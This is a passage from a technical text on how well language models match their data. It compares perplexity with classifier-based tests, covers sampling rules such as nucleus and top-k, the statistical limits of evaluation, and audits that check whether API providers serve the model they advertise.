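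Under Cao and Vempala's definition of advantage, the noisy model is almost indistinguishable from the data, even though 99% of what it generates on its own is gibberish. This agrees with the perplexity result. Because the text before each window is real, the model writes gibberish only when the window starts at the first token of a document, or occasionally at the second. The average advantage over 1,000 positions is about 0.001.

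### Why minimising loss can be enough

The repair requires a distinguisher, and a good one may be hard to find, but Cao and Vempala's main theorem removes the need to find it. Suppose a network has the lowest possible next-token loss for its size, and a distinguisher with an advantage above ε exists. Then a slightly larger network, with room for both the original network and the distinguisher, could reduce the loss by at least ε²/(4k) per token. If the best slightly larger network improves by less than that, no such distinguisher exists.

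Loss can't fall below zero, and a network that gives every token the same probability has a loss of ln V, where V is the vocabulary size. The loss can therefore drop by ε²/(4k) at most 4k ln V/ε² times as the network grows. In the theorem, the developer chooses the starting size at random from a range ten times as long as this maximum. With probability at least 0.9, growing the network from the first size chosen lowers the loss by less than ε²/(4k). Every distinguisher within the size and time limits set beforehand then has an advantage of at most ε against the resulting model.

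This is the closest formal link between the two measures. It shows that a developer who minimises loss alone also removes every fault that a limited classifier could detect in a limited window. Several conditions restrict what it implies about real models:

- The theorem covers recurrent networks, which read text one token at a time and carry a fixed amount of memory forward. Today's large models are transformers.
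- It covers only distinguishers that are recurrent networks of limited size and read at most k tokens at a time. A fault that shows only over a whole document, such as a story that forgets its beginning, can escape them.
- The required size does not depend on the length of the document, but it grows as (k²/ε⁴) × (ℓ + k), where ℓ is the maximum size of the distinguisher. For k = 10 and ε = 0.1, the model has to be about a million times as large as the distinguisher, before counting a constant factor.
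- The model's running time can grow exponentially, since it has to consider every possible continuation of k tokens. For the same k and ε, the upper limit on the running time is a number with thousands of digits.
- The developer must find the network with the lowest loss over the whole data distribution. Actual training only approaches a minimum, and it does so on a finite corpus. Cao and Vempala leave open how much text would be enough.

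Cao and Vempala think the exponential running time is unavoidable for some text. Their example is a corpus in which each document gives a large number followed by its prime factors. A small program can check the factors by multiplying them, but experts believe that no efficient program can find them, so an efficient model would fail this check. For text like this, a classifier can have a large advantage even when no practical amount of training could lower the model's loss further.

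### Residual energy-based models

Researchers have used classifiers to lower the perplexity of real language models. Deng, Bakhtin and colleagues (2020), in *Residual Energy-Based Models for Text Generation*, trained a classifier to tell a language model's text from real text, then combined the two:

P′(x) = Q(x) · e^(−E(x)) / Z

Here E(x) is the energy, a number the classifier calculates for the whole text, and e^(−E(x)) is the classifier's odds that the text is real. For the best possible classifier these odds equal P(x)/Q(x), so multiplying by Q(x) gives P(x) exactly and Z is 1. An ordinary classifier corrects Q(x) only roughly. The companion paper *Residual Energy-Based Models for Text* (2020) motivates this method by noting that classifiers could easily recognise the output of the best language models of the time, so their scores must have contained information that the models lacked.

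Deng and colleagues tested the method on news articles and novels. The language model received 120 tokens of real text and generated the next 40. The table gives perplexities on held-out news for two versions of the base model, with 12 and 24 layers.

| Model | 12 layers | 24 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, 203 million parameters | 17.57 | 14.89 |
| Ordinary language model of twice the size | 15.74 | 13.92 |
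| Base model with a classifier that reads left to right | 15.6 | 13.8 |
| Base model with a classifier that reads in both directions | 14.6 | 13.0 |
| Base model with a larger two-way classifier, pretrained on other text | 14.0 | 12.1 |

Adding a classifier also adds parameters, so the most important comparison is with a larger ordinary language model. A classifier that read left to right was hardly better than using the same parameters to make the language model bigger. That fits the view of Alvarez-Melis and colleagues that training a larger model achieves the same thing. The gain came from classifiers that read in both directions, which an ordinary language model can't do. With a two-way classifier and no outside text, perplexity on the 24-layer base fell to 12.4, compared with 13.92 for an ordinary model of the same total size.

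The drop in perplexity from 14.89 to 12.4 corresponds to 0.18 nats per token, or about 7 nats over a 40-token continuation. This is far more than the half a nat that a single repair step with a yes-or-no distinguisher can guarantee. A yes-or-no answer lowers the probability of every flagged text by the same factor, whereas correcting with the odds can adjust each text by a different amount.

These perplexities are estimates, because there are too many possible 40-token continuations to sum over when computing Z. Deng and colleagues estimated Z from 100,000 samples. They could check the result exactly only for the last token, where it closely matched the estimate. In a comparison of 333 continuations, readers preferred the best version of the combined 12-layer model to the bigger ordinary model about 60% of the time. They showed no clear preference for the bigger ordinary model over the base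 model, even though its perplexity was almost two points lower. The classifier seems to have corrected faults that readers notice and that remained when a left-to-right model was given more parameters.

Later work applies the idea to diffusion language models, which start from a fully masked text and fill in many tokens at a time. These models choose the tokens in each step independently, so the tokens may not fit together. In *Energy-Based Diffusion Language Models for Text Generation*, Xu, Geffner and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier to distinguish real text from the diffusion model's guesses, and used its energies to choose among several candidates at each step. On web text, this reduced the upper limit on perplexity from 23.83 to 21.52, though the true perplexity may have changed by a different amount. An ordinary left-to-right model of similar size had a perplexity of 17.56. *Ultra-Fast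 Language Generation via Discrete Diffusion Divergence Instruct* (2025) and *Distribution Matching Distillation for Continuous Diffusion Language Models* (2026) instead use a classifier's odds in training. The odds estimate a ratio of two probabilities that is too hard to calculate directly, and the training program uses this ratio to decide how to change the model.

Deng and colleagues point out a limit of reweighting. The combined model generates text by drawing many samples from the base model and picking among them according to their energies, so it can only choose from what the base model generates. Reweighting would repair the noisy model almost completely, since about one in a hundred of its documents is an exact draw from P and a classifier can easily find those. It would not help the gapped model, because no realistic number of samples would include any of the documents that model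 almost never generates.

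## What a limited number of documents can establish

The figures for the blurred, gapped and noisy models depend on knowing P and Q exactly. An evaluator knows P only through a finite set of held-out documents, and a different set might have led to a different conclusion. For some measures, collecting enough documents will show which of two models is closer to the data, but for others no number of documents is enough.

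### Measures that a sample can settle

Aiyer and colleagues call a measure of distance evaluable if some score, calculated from held-out documents, reliably puts two models in the right order. The evaluator chooses a tolerance ε and a risk of error δ. There must then be a number of documents, the same for every possible P, with which the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ. If model Q₁ has a score no higher than model Q₂, where lower is better, then

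distance(P, Q₁) ≤ c · distance(P, Q₂) + ε

The measure is strongly evaluable if c can be 1, and weakly evaluable if this works only with some larger c.

A classifier's score fits this scheme. For any class of yes-or-no tests, such as all classifiers of a certain design, the largest difference that any test in the class shows between its share of "yes" answers on real text and on generated text is a distance between P and Q. If the class contains every possible yes-or-no test, this is the total variation distance.

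The VC (Vapnik-Chervonenkis) dimension measures how rich such a class is. It is the size of the largest set of documents for which every possible "yes" or "no" labelling is produced by some test in the class. For example, the class of tests that check whether a document is longer than t tokens, for any t, has a VC dimension of 1. A single document can get either answer, depending on t, but no such test gives "yes" for a 100-token document and "no" for a 200-token one. The class of tests that compare a weighted sum of the counts of 1,000 different words with a threshold, for any weights and threshold, has a VC dimension of 1,001. The class of all tests has an infinite VC dimension.

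Aiyer and colleagues prove that the distance is strongly evaluable exactly when the VC dimension d is finite. The number of documents needed is then of the order of

(d ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ)) / ε²

For the word-count formulas, with ε and δ both at 0.05, the worst-case guarantee requires about 1.2 million documents before a constant factor. A typical comparison may need far fewer. A class of tests with finite dimension can label a large sample in only a limited number of ways, so the results of all its tests approach their true values together as the sample grows. The class of all tests, however, contains one that answers "yes" for exactly the documents in the sample and "no" for everything else, so the largest difference in the sample is close to 1 however good the model is.

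With an infinite VC dimension, the distance is still weakly evaluable with c = 3. A short argument for the total variation distance shows where the 3 comes from. Let A be the set of documents to which Q₁ gives more probability than Q₂ does. The evaluator estimates P(A) from the held-out text and picks the model whose own probability for A is closer to it. Suppose that Q₂ is at distance t from P, but the evaluator picks Q₁. Leaving aside the small sampling error in P(A):

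1. P(A) and Q₂(A) differ by at most t, because total variation distance is the largest difference over all sets.
2. P(A) is at least as close to Q₁(A), or the evaluator would have picked Q₂. So Q₁(A) and Q₂(A) differ by at most 2t.
3. The two models differ most on A, so the distance between them is at most 2t, and Q₁ is at most t + 2t = 3t from P.

Yatracos obtained this factor of three in 1985, and Bousquet, Kane and Moran proved in 2019 that no method of choosing between two candidate models can guarantee a smaller one. The guarantee is of little use for long documents. At 1,000 tokens, the blurred model's total variation distance from the data is 0.97, and three times that exceeds the maximum possible distance of 1. At ten tokens its distance is 0.18, so a model that the evaluator wrongly preferred to it could be at most 0.54 from the data.

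### How unseen documents decide the KL divergence

These results depend on tests whose values have a limit. The log-probability of a document has none, so one document can move the average by any amount. Aiyer and colleagues use this to show that KL divergence is not even weakly evaluable. Their proof compares two models that agree about one common document and disagree about two rare ones:

| Document | Model Q₁ | Model Q₂ |
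|---|---|---|
| Common | 1 − η − ηe^−M | 1 − η − ηe^−M |
| First rare one | ηe^−M | η |
| Second rare one | η | ηe^−M |

Suppose one of these two models is the data distribution, but the evaluator does not know which. The correct model has a KL divergence of 0 and the other has ηM(1 − e^−M), which is 10 nats if η is one in a million and M is 10 million. A set of 1,000 held-out documents has a 99.9% chance of containing neither rare document. If it contains neither, both models give it exactly the same probability, so no score computed from it can identify the correct model better than a guess. A million documents would probably include a rare one, but the same problem arises if η is one in a billion and M is 10 billion. The total variation distance between the models is only about η, so a measure based on it would rightly rate them as about equally good.

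Ignoring extreme values does not always solve the problem. Aiyer and colleagues also study the coverage profile, the share of real text to which the model gives at most 1/N of its true probability. This share can't exceed 1, but it depends on a sharp threshold. If a model gives a common document almost exactly 1/N of its true probability, a change in P too small for any sample to detect can move that document across the threshold and change the share from nearly 1 to 0.

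### When perplexity picks the wrong model

Perplexity also fails as a guide to total variation distance, regardless of sample size. The noisy model's total variation distance from the data is 0.99 and the gapped model's is 0.001, yet the noisy model has the lower perplexity.

With more held-out documents, perplexity is more likely to rank the two models in the wrong order. The gapped model gets the worse score in about 97% of samples of 10,000 documents and in practically all samples of 100,000. Aiyer and colleagues prove that such a pair of models exists for any factor c, so perplexity does not even weakly evaluate total variation distance.

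Perplexity does give the right order if at least one of the two models is already very close to the data, in the sense that for every document

(1 − Δ) P(x) ≤ Q(x) ≤ (1 + Δ) P(x)

When Δ is of order ε², on the order of ln(1/δ)/ε² documents are enough to rank the models correctly by total variation distance, up to the tolerance ε. The good model's loss is then close to the best possible, and a model far from P is unlikely to match it over that many documents.

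The condition is very strict for whole documents. If ε is 0.1, the model must get the probability of every document right to within about 1%. The blurred model, whose perplexity is only 1% too high, typically gets a document's probability wrong by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Aiyer and colleagues still think the result supports using perplexity in practice, provided evaluators know something about the models they are comparing.

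### The defence of paired comparisons

A defender of perplexity can reply that these are worst cases, and that real models cannot have a loss of 10 million nats on one document. An evaluator can prevent such losses by mixing a small amount of a uniform distribution into each prediction. If 0.01% of the probability is spread evenly over a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, every token has a probability of at least one in a billion. This adds at most about 0.0001 nats per token to the loss and limits the total loss on a 1,000-token document to about 20,700 nats.

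The rare documents that a sample misses now have a limited effect. If a kind of document is absent from a sample of 100,000, its true frequency is below 3 in 100,000 with 95% confidence, so it can change the average loss by at most 0.62 nats per document, or 0.0006 per token. That is far smaller than a difference of 0.01 between two models. With only 10,000 documents, the limit is 0.006 per token, which is not negligible.

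Scoring both models on the same documents removes most of the sampling error from the comparison. Suppose the loss varies between documents with a standard deviation of 300 nats, because some texts are harder to predict than others, but the difference between the two models varies by only 30. On 1,000 shared documents, the standard error of the average difference is 0.95 nats, so a true gap of 10 nats is easy to detect. If the evaluator scored each model on its own 1,000 documents, the standard error would be 13.4 nats, too large to detect the same gap reliably.

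The arithmetic is correct, but there is little direct evidence about real models. Ivanov found a strong correlation between perplexities on different kinds of text. This is some evidence that rankings don't depend on a few unusual documents, since rankings that did would probably change from one corpus to the next. An evaluator can check whether a few documents determine a particular comparison by removing the 1% on which the models differ most and seeing whether the order changes. However, pairing does not help with the noisy and gapped models, where perplexity accurately measures something other than total variation distance.

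### Scores close to 50%

A classifier test avoids the unlimited losses, but it can easily miss a small difference. Solving the earlier formula for power gives the number of test documents needed:

n = ( z_α/2 + z_β √(1/4 − ε²) )² / ε²

Here ε is the classifier's true accuracy minus 1/2, and z_β is 0.84 for a power of 80%. At a 5% risk of a false alarm, the formula gives these numbers:

| True accuracy | Test documents for 80% power |
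|---|---|
| 55% | 620 |
| 52% | 3,900 |
| 51% | 15,450 |
| 50.5% | 62,000 |
| 50.05% | 6.2 million |

Detecting an accuracy half as far from 50% takes four times as many test documents, and the table doesn't count the documents needed to train the classifier. A score of exactly 50% on 1,000 test documents is compatible with a true accuracy of up to 52.6%. That range applies only to the classifier that the evaluator trained, and the best possible classifier might be more accurate.

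The last row is the gapped model, which omits 0.1% of real documents. Accuracy is an inefficient statistic for this kind of fault, because the classifier can identify the omitted documents but does no better than chance on the rest. An evaluator who already suspected which kind of document was missing could count the test documents of that kind, and reject equality if there were at least five and all were real. If the model matched its data, five such documents would all be real only once in 32 tests. This method needs about 13,400 test documents for 80% power, compared with 6.2 million for accuracy. A classifier can do the same if its training documents include enough of the omitted kind and the evaluator examines its most confident answers rather than its overall accuracy.

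Statistical theory suggests that a classifier barely better than chance can still give a significant result when its accuracy is used as a test. Ramdas and colleagues studied two bell-shaped distributions with different means. If each observation consists of d measurements, learning an accurate classifier in this problem takes on the order of d observations, but detecting that the means differ takes only on the order of √d. With 10,000 measurements per observation, that is 10,000 observations compared with 100, before constant factors.

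In the 2021 version of this work, Kim, Ramdas and colleagues prove that the power of the test approaches 1 for any classifier whose true accuracy stays above chance by some fixed amount as the data grow. This holds whether the test uses shuffled labels or the normal approximation. For text, the accuracy condition is doubtful, since the theorem does not guarantee that a particular classifier will learn anything about a particular difference.

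### Is a company serving the model it advertises?

Detecting quantised language models is a practical problem that shows how often tests miss differences known to exist. Many companies charge for access to models whose weights are public. A company can cut its costs by quantising the model, which means storing each weight with fewer bits. This slightly changes the model's probabilities, but customers see only the text. An experimenter can run both versions and so knows that their distributions differ. The unquantised model serves as the reference, in place of real text.

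*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compared five models with versions of themselves that had been watermarked or quantised to 4, 8 or 16 bits. Each model continued 25 short Wikipedia passages in five languages, writing up to 50 tokens per continuation. The test counted the positions at which two continuations had the same token, then checked whether continuations from the same source matched more often than continuations from different sources. With 250 continuations from each source and a 5% false alarm rate, the median power was 77.4%, though power was much lower for the 16-bit versions.

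Gao and colleagues also tried a test that counts only identical continuations. With enough text, this test would detect any difference, but a small sample may contain no identical continuations. The test that counts matching positions can't detect every difference, but it had more power at these sample sizes. As with the VC dimension, a test that covers fewer kinds of difference needs less text.

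"Model Equality Testing: Which Model Is This API Serving?" tested 31 services offering Meta's Llama models at nine companies in summer 2024 and flagged 11 as different from the weights Meta had published. Each audit cost less than a dollar. At the company Perplexity, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 was about as far from Meta's version as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was.

Trained classifiers did much worse. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained four kinds of classifier to tell the output of four models from that of their 8-bit versions, using 10,000 texts from each version for training and 1,000 for testing. Accuracy ranged from 48.7% to 51.65%. In an earlier study, the same classifiers had reached about 98% when distinguishing unrelated models and 80% for models of different sizes in one series.

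With 2,000 test texts, the standard deviation of a guessing classifier's accuracy is 1.1 percentage points, so a single result could not rule out a true accuracy of 51%. But each classifier was tested on eight pairs, or 16,000 texts, and none averaged more than 50.3%. These classifiers had learned almost nothing, even though the two versions were different models.

Cai and colleagues also repeated the position-matching test on 8-bit versions. For smaller models its power was below 20% and often close to 5%, the rate that false alarms alone would produce. The median power in the first study was much higher, probably in part because it included watermarks and 4-bit versions, which change the text more. The test worked better for a larger model, but a company could defeat it by sending only a fifth of the requests to the cheaper version.

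Auditors who can use the reference model's probabilities need less text from the company. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) asked the company for one answer to each prompt and generated many answers with their own copy of the model. They scored each answer by how highly the reference model ranked its tokens, then found the position of the company's score among the scores of their own answers. If the models are the same, every position is equally likely, so the positions should be evenly spread over many prompts. With the same number of requests, this test had more power than position matching for every kind of substitution they tried. The rank-based score also separated a model from its 4-bit version better than log-likelihood, from which perplexity is calculated.

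An auditor gets the strongest evidence by also knowing the random numbers used in sampling. A sampling program generates them from a starting value called a seed, so an auditor with the same seed can repeat the draws. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which more than 98% of tokens then matched when the company was honest. The method detected 4-bit quantisation almost perfectly (AUC above 0.999) from 300 tokens, while Gao and colleagues used up to 12,500 tokens from each source.

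Copies of the same model also give slightly different outputs, because different hardware and software round numbers differently. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several services, always choosing the most likely token, and never got exactly the same output as their own copy gave. With enough data, a test of exact equality would therefore reject honest companies too. Gao and colleagues allowed for this by flagging a service only if it differed from both the full-precision and the 16-bit version. Karvonen and colleagues set their threshold from the differences among several setups they considered acceptable.

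### Differences that take too much computing to find

Some differences are too hard to compute, so even unlimited text would not reveal them. Cao and Vempala describe a corpus of large numbers and their prime factors. A program can generate these documents with exactly the right frequencies by choosing two random primes, multiplying them and printing the product first. But a model that writes one token at a time has to print the product before it has any factors, which makes the factors hard to predict. If factoring is as hard as experts believe, the total variation distance between any efficient model of this kind and the data is at least 0.99 once the numbers are long enough.

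The example also shows a weakness of perplexity. The product determines the factors, so their digits add nothing to the entropy of the text. A model that can only guess them has a loss of about 2.3 nats per digit, or 690 nats on a factor of 300 digits. It would have the same loss on random digits, so a developer can't tell from the loss whether the digits are predictable.

A classifier can still detect wrong factors by multiplying them, but classifiers fail on pseudorandom text. Suppose a cryptographic program calculates each 1,000-digit document from a secret 100-digit seed, so there are at most 10¹⁰⁰ possible documents. A model that chooses all 1,000 digits at random spreads its probability evenly over 10¹⁰⁰⁰ documents, so its total variation distance from the data is practically 1 and its KL divergence is at least 2,072 nats. But if the program is secure, no efficient classifier can do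 noticeably better than chance, however many documents it is given.

Perplexity has the same limitation. Cao and Vempala relate their work to a theorem that Andrew Yao proved in 1982. An efficient program can distinguish a source of bits from random ones if and only if an efficient program can predict the source's next bit better than chance. For the digits in the example, this means that no efficient model can get its perplexity noticeably below 10 per digit, although a model with unlimited computing power could reach 1.26. Developers would see a classifier at 50% accuracy and a perplexity that no larger model improved, and would conclude that the match was perfect. They would be wrong by the exact distances, but nobody with ordinary computing power could tell the model's digits from the real ones.

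## Classifier tests on the text of current models, and the part played by the sampling rule

A classifier test evaluates a model together with its sampling rule, while perplexity evaluates the model alone. Generated text follows the model's distribution only under plain sampling, and most published tests use other sampling rules. Much of the tested text also comes from chat models, which developers have trained to write differently from their original data. A classifier accuracy of 95% may therefore reflect the sampling rule or the chat training more than any failure to learn the data.

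### Temperature, top-k and nucleus sampling

Three sampling rules are especially common. Dubois, Yvon and Piantanida (2025), in *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts*, write each of them as a change to the model's next-token probabilities:

- Temperature raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. At T = 1 nothing changes, which is plain sampling. A lower temperature moves probability towards the likeliest tokens, and a higher one spreads it more evenly.
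- Top-k sampling keeps the k likeliest tokens, gives every other token a probability of zero and rescales.
- Nucleus sampling, also called top-p, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, and gives the rest a probability of zero. It keeps few tokens where the next word is nearly certain and many where several would do.

Suppose a model has learned the language of four strings perfectly. After "the", it gives "dog" a probability of 3/4 and "cat" 1/4. Nucleus sampling with p = 0.7 keeps only "dog", since 3/4 is more than 0.7, so no generated string contains "cat". After "the dog", the most likely word is "barks", but its probability of 2/3 is less than 0.7, so the rule keeps "sleeps" as well. The table shows the distribution over whole strings under four rules.

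| Sampling rule | the dog barks | the dog sleeps | the cat sleeps | the cat purrs | KL(P‖Q) | Best classifier accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0 | 50% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.19 bits | 61% |
| Nucleus, p = 0.7 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 | infinite | 62.5% |
| Top-k, k = 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | infinite | 75% |

The model is the same in every row, and its perplexity is 1.35, the lowest possible for this language. The best possible classifier still beats chance against three of the four generators. The sampling rule introduced the difference it detects, so further training on the data would not remove it.

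### Human text that a generator cannot produce

If the sampling rule gives zero probability to any token of a held-out document, the generator gives the whole document zero probability, and its perplexity is infinite. Evaluators avoid this by computing perplexity from the model's unaltered probabilities, but then the score doesn't describe the text that users receive.

Users are often better off without the excluded tokens. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2020), Holtzman and colleagues found that searching for the most probable text leads to degenerate output. They also considered the unlikely end of the model's distribution unreliable, so they introduced nucleus sampling, which cuts it off. Even a small chance of an unsuitable token at each step spoils many long texts, and nucleus sampling scored better than plain sampling in the MAUVE experiments. A generator can therefore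 produce text that reads better than plain samples from the same model and still have infinite perplexity.

Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *The Truncation Blind Spot*, measured how much human writing such rules exclude. At every token in 5,261 human texts from fiction, Wikipedia and news, they checked whether the rule would have allowed the writer's choice, given the text so far. The table shows averages over five models with public weights. The last column adds a rough calculation that treats exclusions as independent.

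| Sampling rule | Human tokens excluded | Chance that a 100-token human text has no excluded token |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k, k = 10 | 18.1% | 1 in 470 million |
| Top-k, k = 50 | 8.1% | 1 in 4,700 |
| Nucleus, p = 0.9 | 8.0% | 1 in 4,200 |
| Nucleus, p = 0.95 | 3.9% | 1 in 53 |
| Nucleus, p = 0.99 | 0.8% | 45% |

Exclusions in real text are not independent, so the last column is only a guide, but it shows why even a small share of excluded tokens matters so much over a whole document. A classifier that knew the model and the sampling rule could look for an excluded token, since a text that contains one cannot have come from the generator. At p = 0.9 it would be right more than 99.9% of the time on 100-token texts, however good the model was.

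Most of the words people choose are ones the model also considers likely. When the model's candidates were ranked by probability, the token a person chose had a median rank between 1 and 2 and a mean rank between 50 and 155, depending on the kind of text. The excluded words are mainly content words. In a separate analysis of three sizes of GPT-2, the top-10 rule excluded 42% of the tokens in content words, such as nouns and verbs, and 12% of those in function words, such as "the" and "of".

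Averaged over the five models, nucleus sampling at p = 0.9 keeps tokens that hold 92% of the model's probability and include 91% of the tokens in human text. For the top-10 rule, the figures are 82% and 81%. Plain sampling would therefore produce unlikely tokens about as often as people do. This is weak evidence of a good fit, because a model can give unlikely tokens the right total probability and still divide it wrongly among them.

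### Classifiers that see only two numbers

Garcés Arias and colleagues generated 1.86 million texts of up to 256 tokens, using six models and 59 settings of five sampling and search methods, and tested whether classifiers could tell them from human writing. They measured the predictability of each text as its average log-probability per token under a separate model, OPT-2.7B. Generative perplexity is calculated from this same average. They also measured lexical diversity, which falls when a text repeats the same sequences of two, three or four words.

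Three simple classifiers that received only these numbers reached a mean AUC of between 0.968 and 0.974. The mean covers 1,062 combinations of model, kind of text and setting, and the result varied with the method:

| Method | Mean AUC |
|---|---|
| Beam search, which looks for the most probable text | 0.997 |
| Contrastive search, which penalises repetition | 0.981 |
| Temperature | 0.957 |
| Nucleus sampling | 0.956 |
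| Top-k sampling | 0.948 |

These figures show that the generators' text differs from human writing, but not how much of the difference is due to the models. Two further experiments point to the sampling rule. In the first, a classifier trained only on text from GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model, reached a mean AUC of 0.949 on text from five newer models, compared with 0.950 for classifiers trained on each newer model's own text. Such good transfer would be surprising if the classifier had relied on errors particular to GPT-2 XL. But Garcés Arias and colleagues note that repetition may also contribute to the features that all the models share.

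The second experiment kept the model fixed and changed only the sampling rule. It replaced nucleus sampling with rules that keep every token above a minimum probability. These rules exclude fewer of the tokens in human text. For Qwen2-7B, the AUC of one classifier fell by as much as 0.14. For GPT-2 XL, the results were mixed, and some of the rules that excluded fewer tokens made its text easier to recognise. The sampling rule affects the score, but the share of excluded tokens does not fully explain the effect.

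Some of the lowest scores came from texts sampled at a temperature of 1. On news, the AUC was 0.53 for Falcon 2 with one classifier and 0.62 for GPT-2 XL. A classifier given only two numbers can miss nearly every difference in wording, grammar or content, so the low score for Falcon 2 does not establish that it writes news almost exactly as journalists do. The program that generated the texts may also have applied a default truncation on top of the stated temperature, in which case the texts were not plain samples.

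The AUC is also a poor guide to quality. Across 300 texts that people rated from 1 to 5, the correlation between the rating and the classifier's estimated probability that a machine wrote the text was only 0.10. Beam search had the lowest average rating, 2.00, compared with 3.26 for human text. Some contrastive search settings were among the hardest to recognise, but contrastive search averaged only 2.30.

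### Plain samples from a base model

The most direct test of fit uses a base model, one that has only been pretrained. Dubois and colleagues used the base model Llama-3.2-3B. They took 2,000 human texts from 11 subject areas, with a prompt for each, and generated a counterpart to every text under 37 settings, one of which was plain sampling. They then computed the perplexity of the human and generated texts.

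| Source of the text | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Human writers | 14.3 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 2.6 |
| Nucleus, p = 0.9 | 10.4 |
| Nucleus, p = 0.95 | 19.1 |
| Plain sampling | 38.1 |
| Temperature 1.2 | 7,049 |

The meaning of these figures depends on which model scored the text. Dubois and colleagues don't name it next to the figures, but the correlations they report elsewhere match those for perplexity under Llama-3.2-3B, so the generating model almost certainly scored its own text. If so, the figure for human text is an ordinary perplexity, and the others are generative perplexities.

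In the row for plain sampling, the model's own samples were much harder to predict than human text. If Q were equal to P, the two would have the same average log-probability under the model. Exposure bias is one possible reason for the gap. Another is that some of the human texts may have been in the training data, which would have lowered their perplexity. The human texts include BBC articles from a collection published in 2006.

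The averages are also unstable. Locally typical sampling, which favours tokens of about average surprise, gave a perplexity of 307 at one setting but 6.5 and 19.7 at the neighbouring settings. A few extreme texts probably determine such figures.

Generated text can have the same perplexity as human writing and still differ from it. With some value of p between 0.9 and 0.95, nucleus sampling would presumably have a perplexity of about 14.3, but the generator would still never produce many of the words people use. The average perplexity can also match that of human writing when some generated texts are too predictable and others are too strange.

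Dubois and colleagues then trained a classifier, adapted from the language model RoBERTa, to tell the generated texts from the human ones. It was 96% accurate when the generated texts used for training and testing all came from plain sampling. This accuracy gives a valid lower limit on the difference between the generated and human texts, and neither truncation nor chat training can explain it.

A classifier accuracy of 96% doesn't show that the model learned its data badly. The generated texts averaged about 375 tokens. If a model's errors were spread evenly over the tokens, the best possible classifier would reach 96% on texts of this length when the model's perplexity was only about 1.6% above the lowest possible value, a gap of about 0.016 nats per token. An actual classifier would need a larger gap.

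The human texts were also not a sample of Llama's training data. A typical prompt introduced the full text of a named research paper's abstract. On the web, many things other than the abstract might follow such a sentence, so the model could have continued the prompt just as its training data would and still produced text distinguishable from the human texts. The 96% reflects both this mismatch and the model's own errors, and the experiment can't separate them.

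A cleaner test would use a base model with a public training corpus. The evaluator would collect new documents the same way the corpus was collected, generate whole documents from the model by plain sampling, and train a strong classifier to tell the two sets apart. This is feasible for the OLMo and Apertus models, whose training data are public, as Laubrock (2026) notes in *Represented but misread*. Neither Dubois and colleagues nor Garcés Arias and colleagues ran such a test.

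### Chat models

To change what a base model writes, developers turn it into a chat model by training it further on example conversations and on judgments of which answers are better. Given a question, a base model may produce a list of similar questions, because such lists are common on the web, while a chat model answers the question. A classifier that recognises a chat model's text may therefore only be detecting that this training worked. Garcés Arias and colleagues found AUCs above 0.98 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, but these results are almost no evidence of how closely either model's base version matched its data.

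In *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*, Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026) used plain sampling throughout, so a modified sampling rule cannot explain any differences they found between human and generated text. Seven chat models with public weights wrote texts of about 400 tokens in five registers, which are varieties of language suited to a situation: conversation, academic writing, instructions, fiction and news. Nieth and colleagues counted 67 grammatical and lexical features in each text, such as past-tense verbs and contractions. They then compared 600 human and 600 generated texts per register, using a test that compares average similarities within and between samples rather than a classifier.

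The distance between two sets of human texts was at most about 0.0025 in every register. Every model was farther than that from human writing in every register, by the widest margin in conversation. The models generally used longer words than people did, and more nouns formed from verbs or adjectives, such as "development". Qwen models came closest to human writing in conversation, fiction and news, and Apertus 70B in academic writing and instructions. Including up to three human examples in the prompt sometimes helped, though usually only a little.

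Since the gap cannot come from the sampling rule, it must come from the models and the prompts. Nieth and colleagues suspect that chat training is one cause. They cite a 2025 study by Reinhart and colleagues in which the base version of Llama was much closer to human writing than the chat version when both continued a human text.

In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues, 2025), nine open models imitated particular users by writing one-sentence replies to posts on X, Bluesky and Reddit. For each set-up, the researchers trained a classifier on equal numbers of real and generated replies, tested it on other replies, and averaged the results of three runs. When the prompt included a description of the user, accuracy never fell below 85%. Replies from base versions of Llama, Mistral and Apertus were the hardest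 to tell from human ones. Replies from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 were no closer to human writing than those from much smaller models.

An accuracy of 85% on a single sentence indicates a large difference. The total variation distance must be at least 0.70, so by Pinsker's inequality the KL divergence is at least 0.98 nats per reply. For a reply of 25 tokens, that is 0.04 nats per token, four times the gap of the blurred model. But this bound applies to the generators as they were run, at a temperature of 0.8 and with only a short description of each user. It doesn't show that the base models' perplexity on social media posts is 4% too high.

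Giving the model more information about the users, and in some cases training it further on their replies, lowered the classifier's accuracy to roughly 70–80%. But on average, the model's replies moved slightly further in meaning from what the users had actually written. The classifier could not detect this because it was given only the replies, not the posts they answered. A model that gave ordinary replies to the wrong posts would have passed the test.

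### Models trained on the target text

If chat training moves a model away from a body of text, further training on that text should bring it back. Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025) measured how far it does so in *When Detection Fails*. They collected 11,000 human tweets on 11 controversial topics and asked four chat models to write a tweet with the same topic and point of view as each one. They then trained copies of the models on up to 2,000 other tweets and repeated the task. For each model and copy, they trained a new RoBERTa classifier to tell human tweets from generated ones. The table shows the classifiers' accuracy.

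| Model | Chat model | After training on 2,000 tweets |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.9% | 71.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 99.7% | 74.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 99.2% | 80.3% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 99.0% | 83.8% |

The first column shows how much a chat model's usual style can differ from a particular kind of text. GPT-4o's tweets were longer than the human ones, rarely mentioned other users, and contained more emojis in almost every comparison. After the extra training, the differences in emojis and length were negligible, but hashtags went from too common to too rare.

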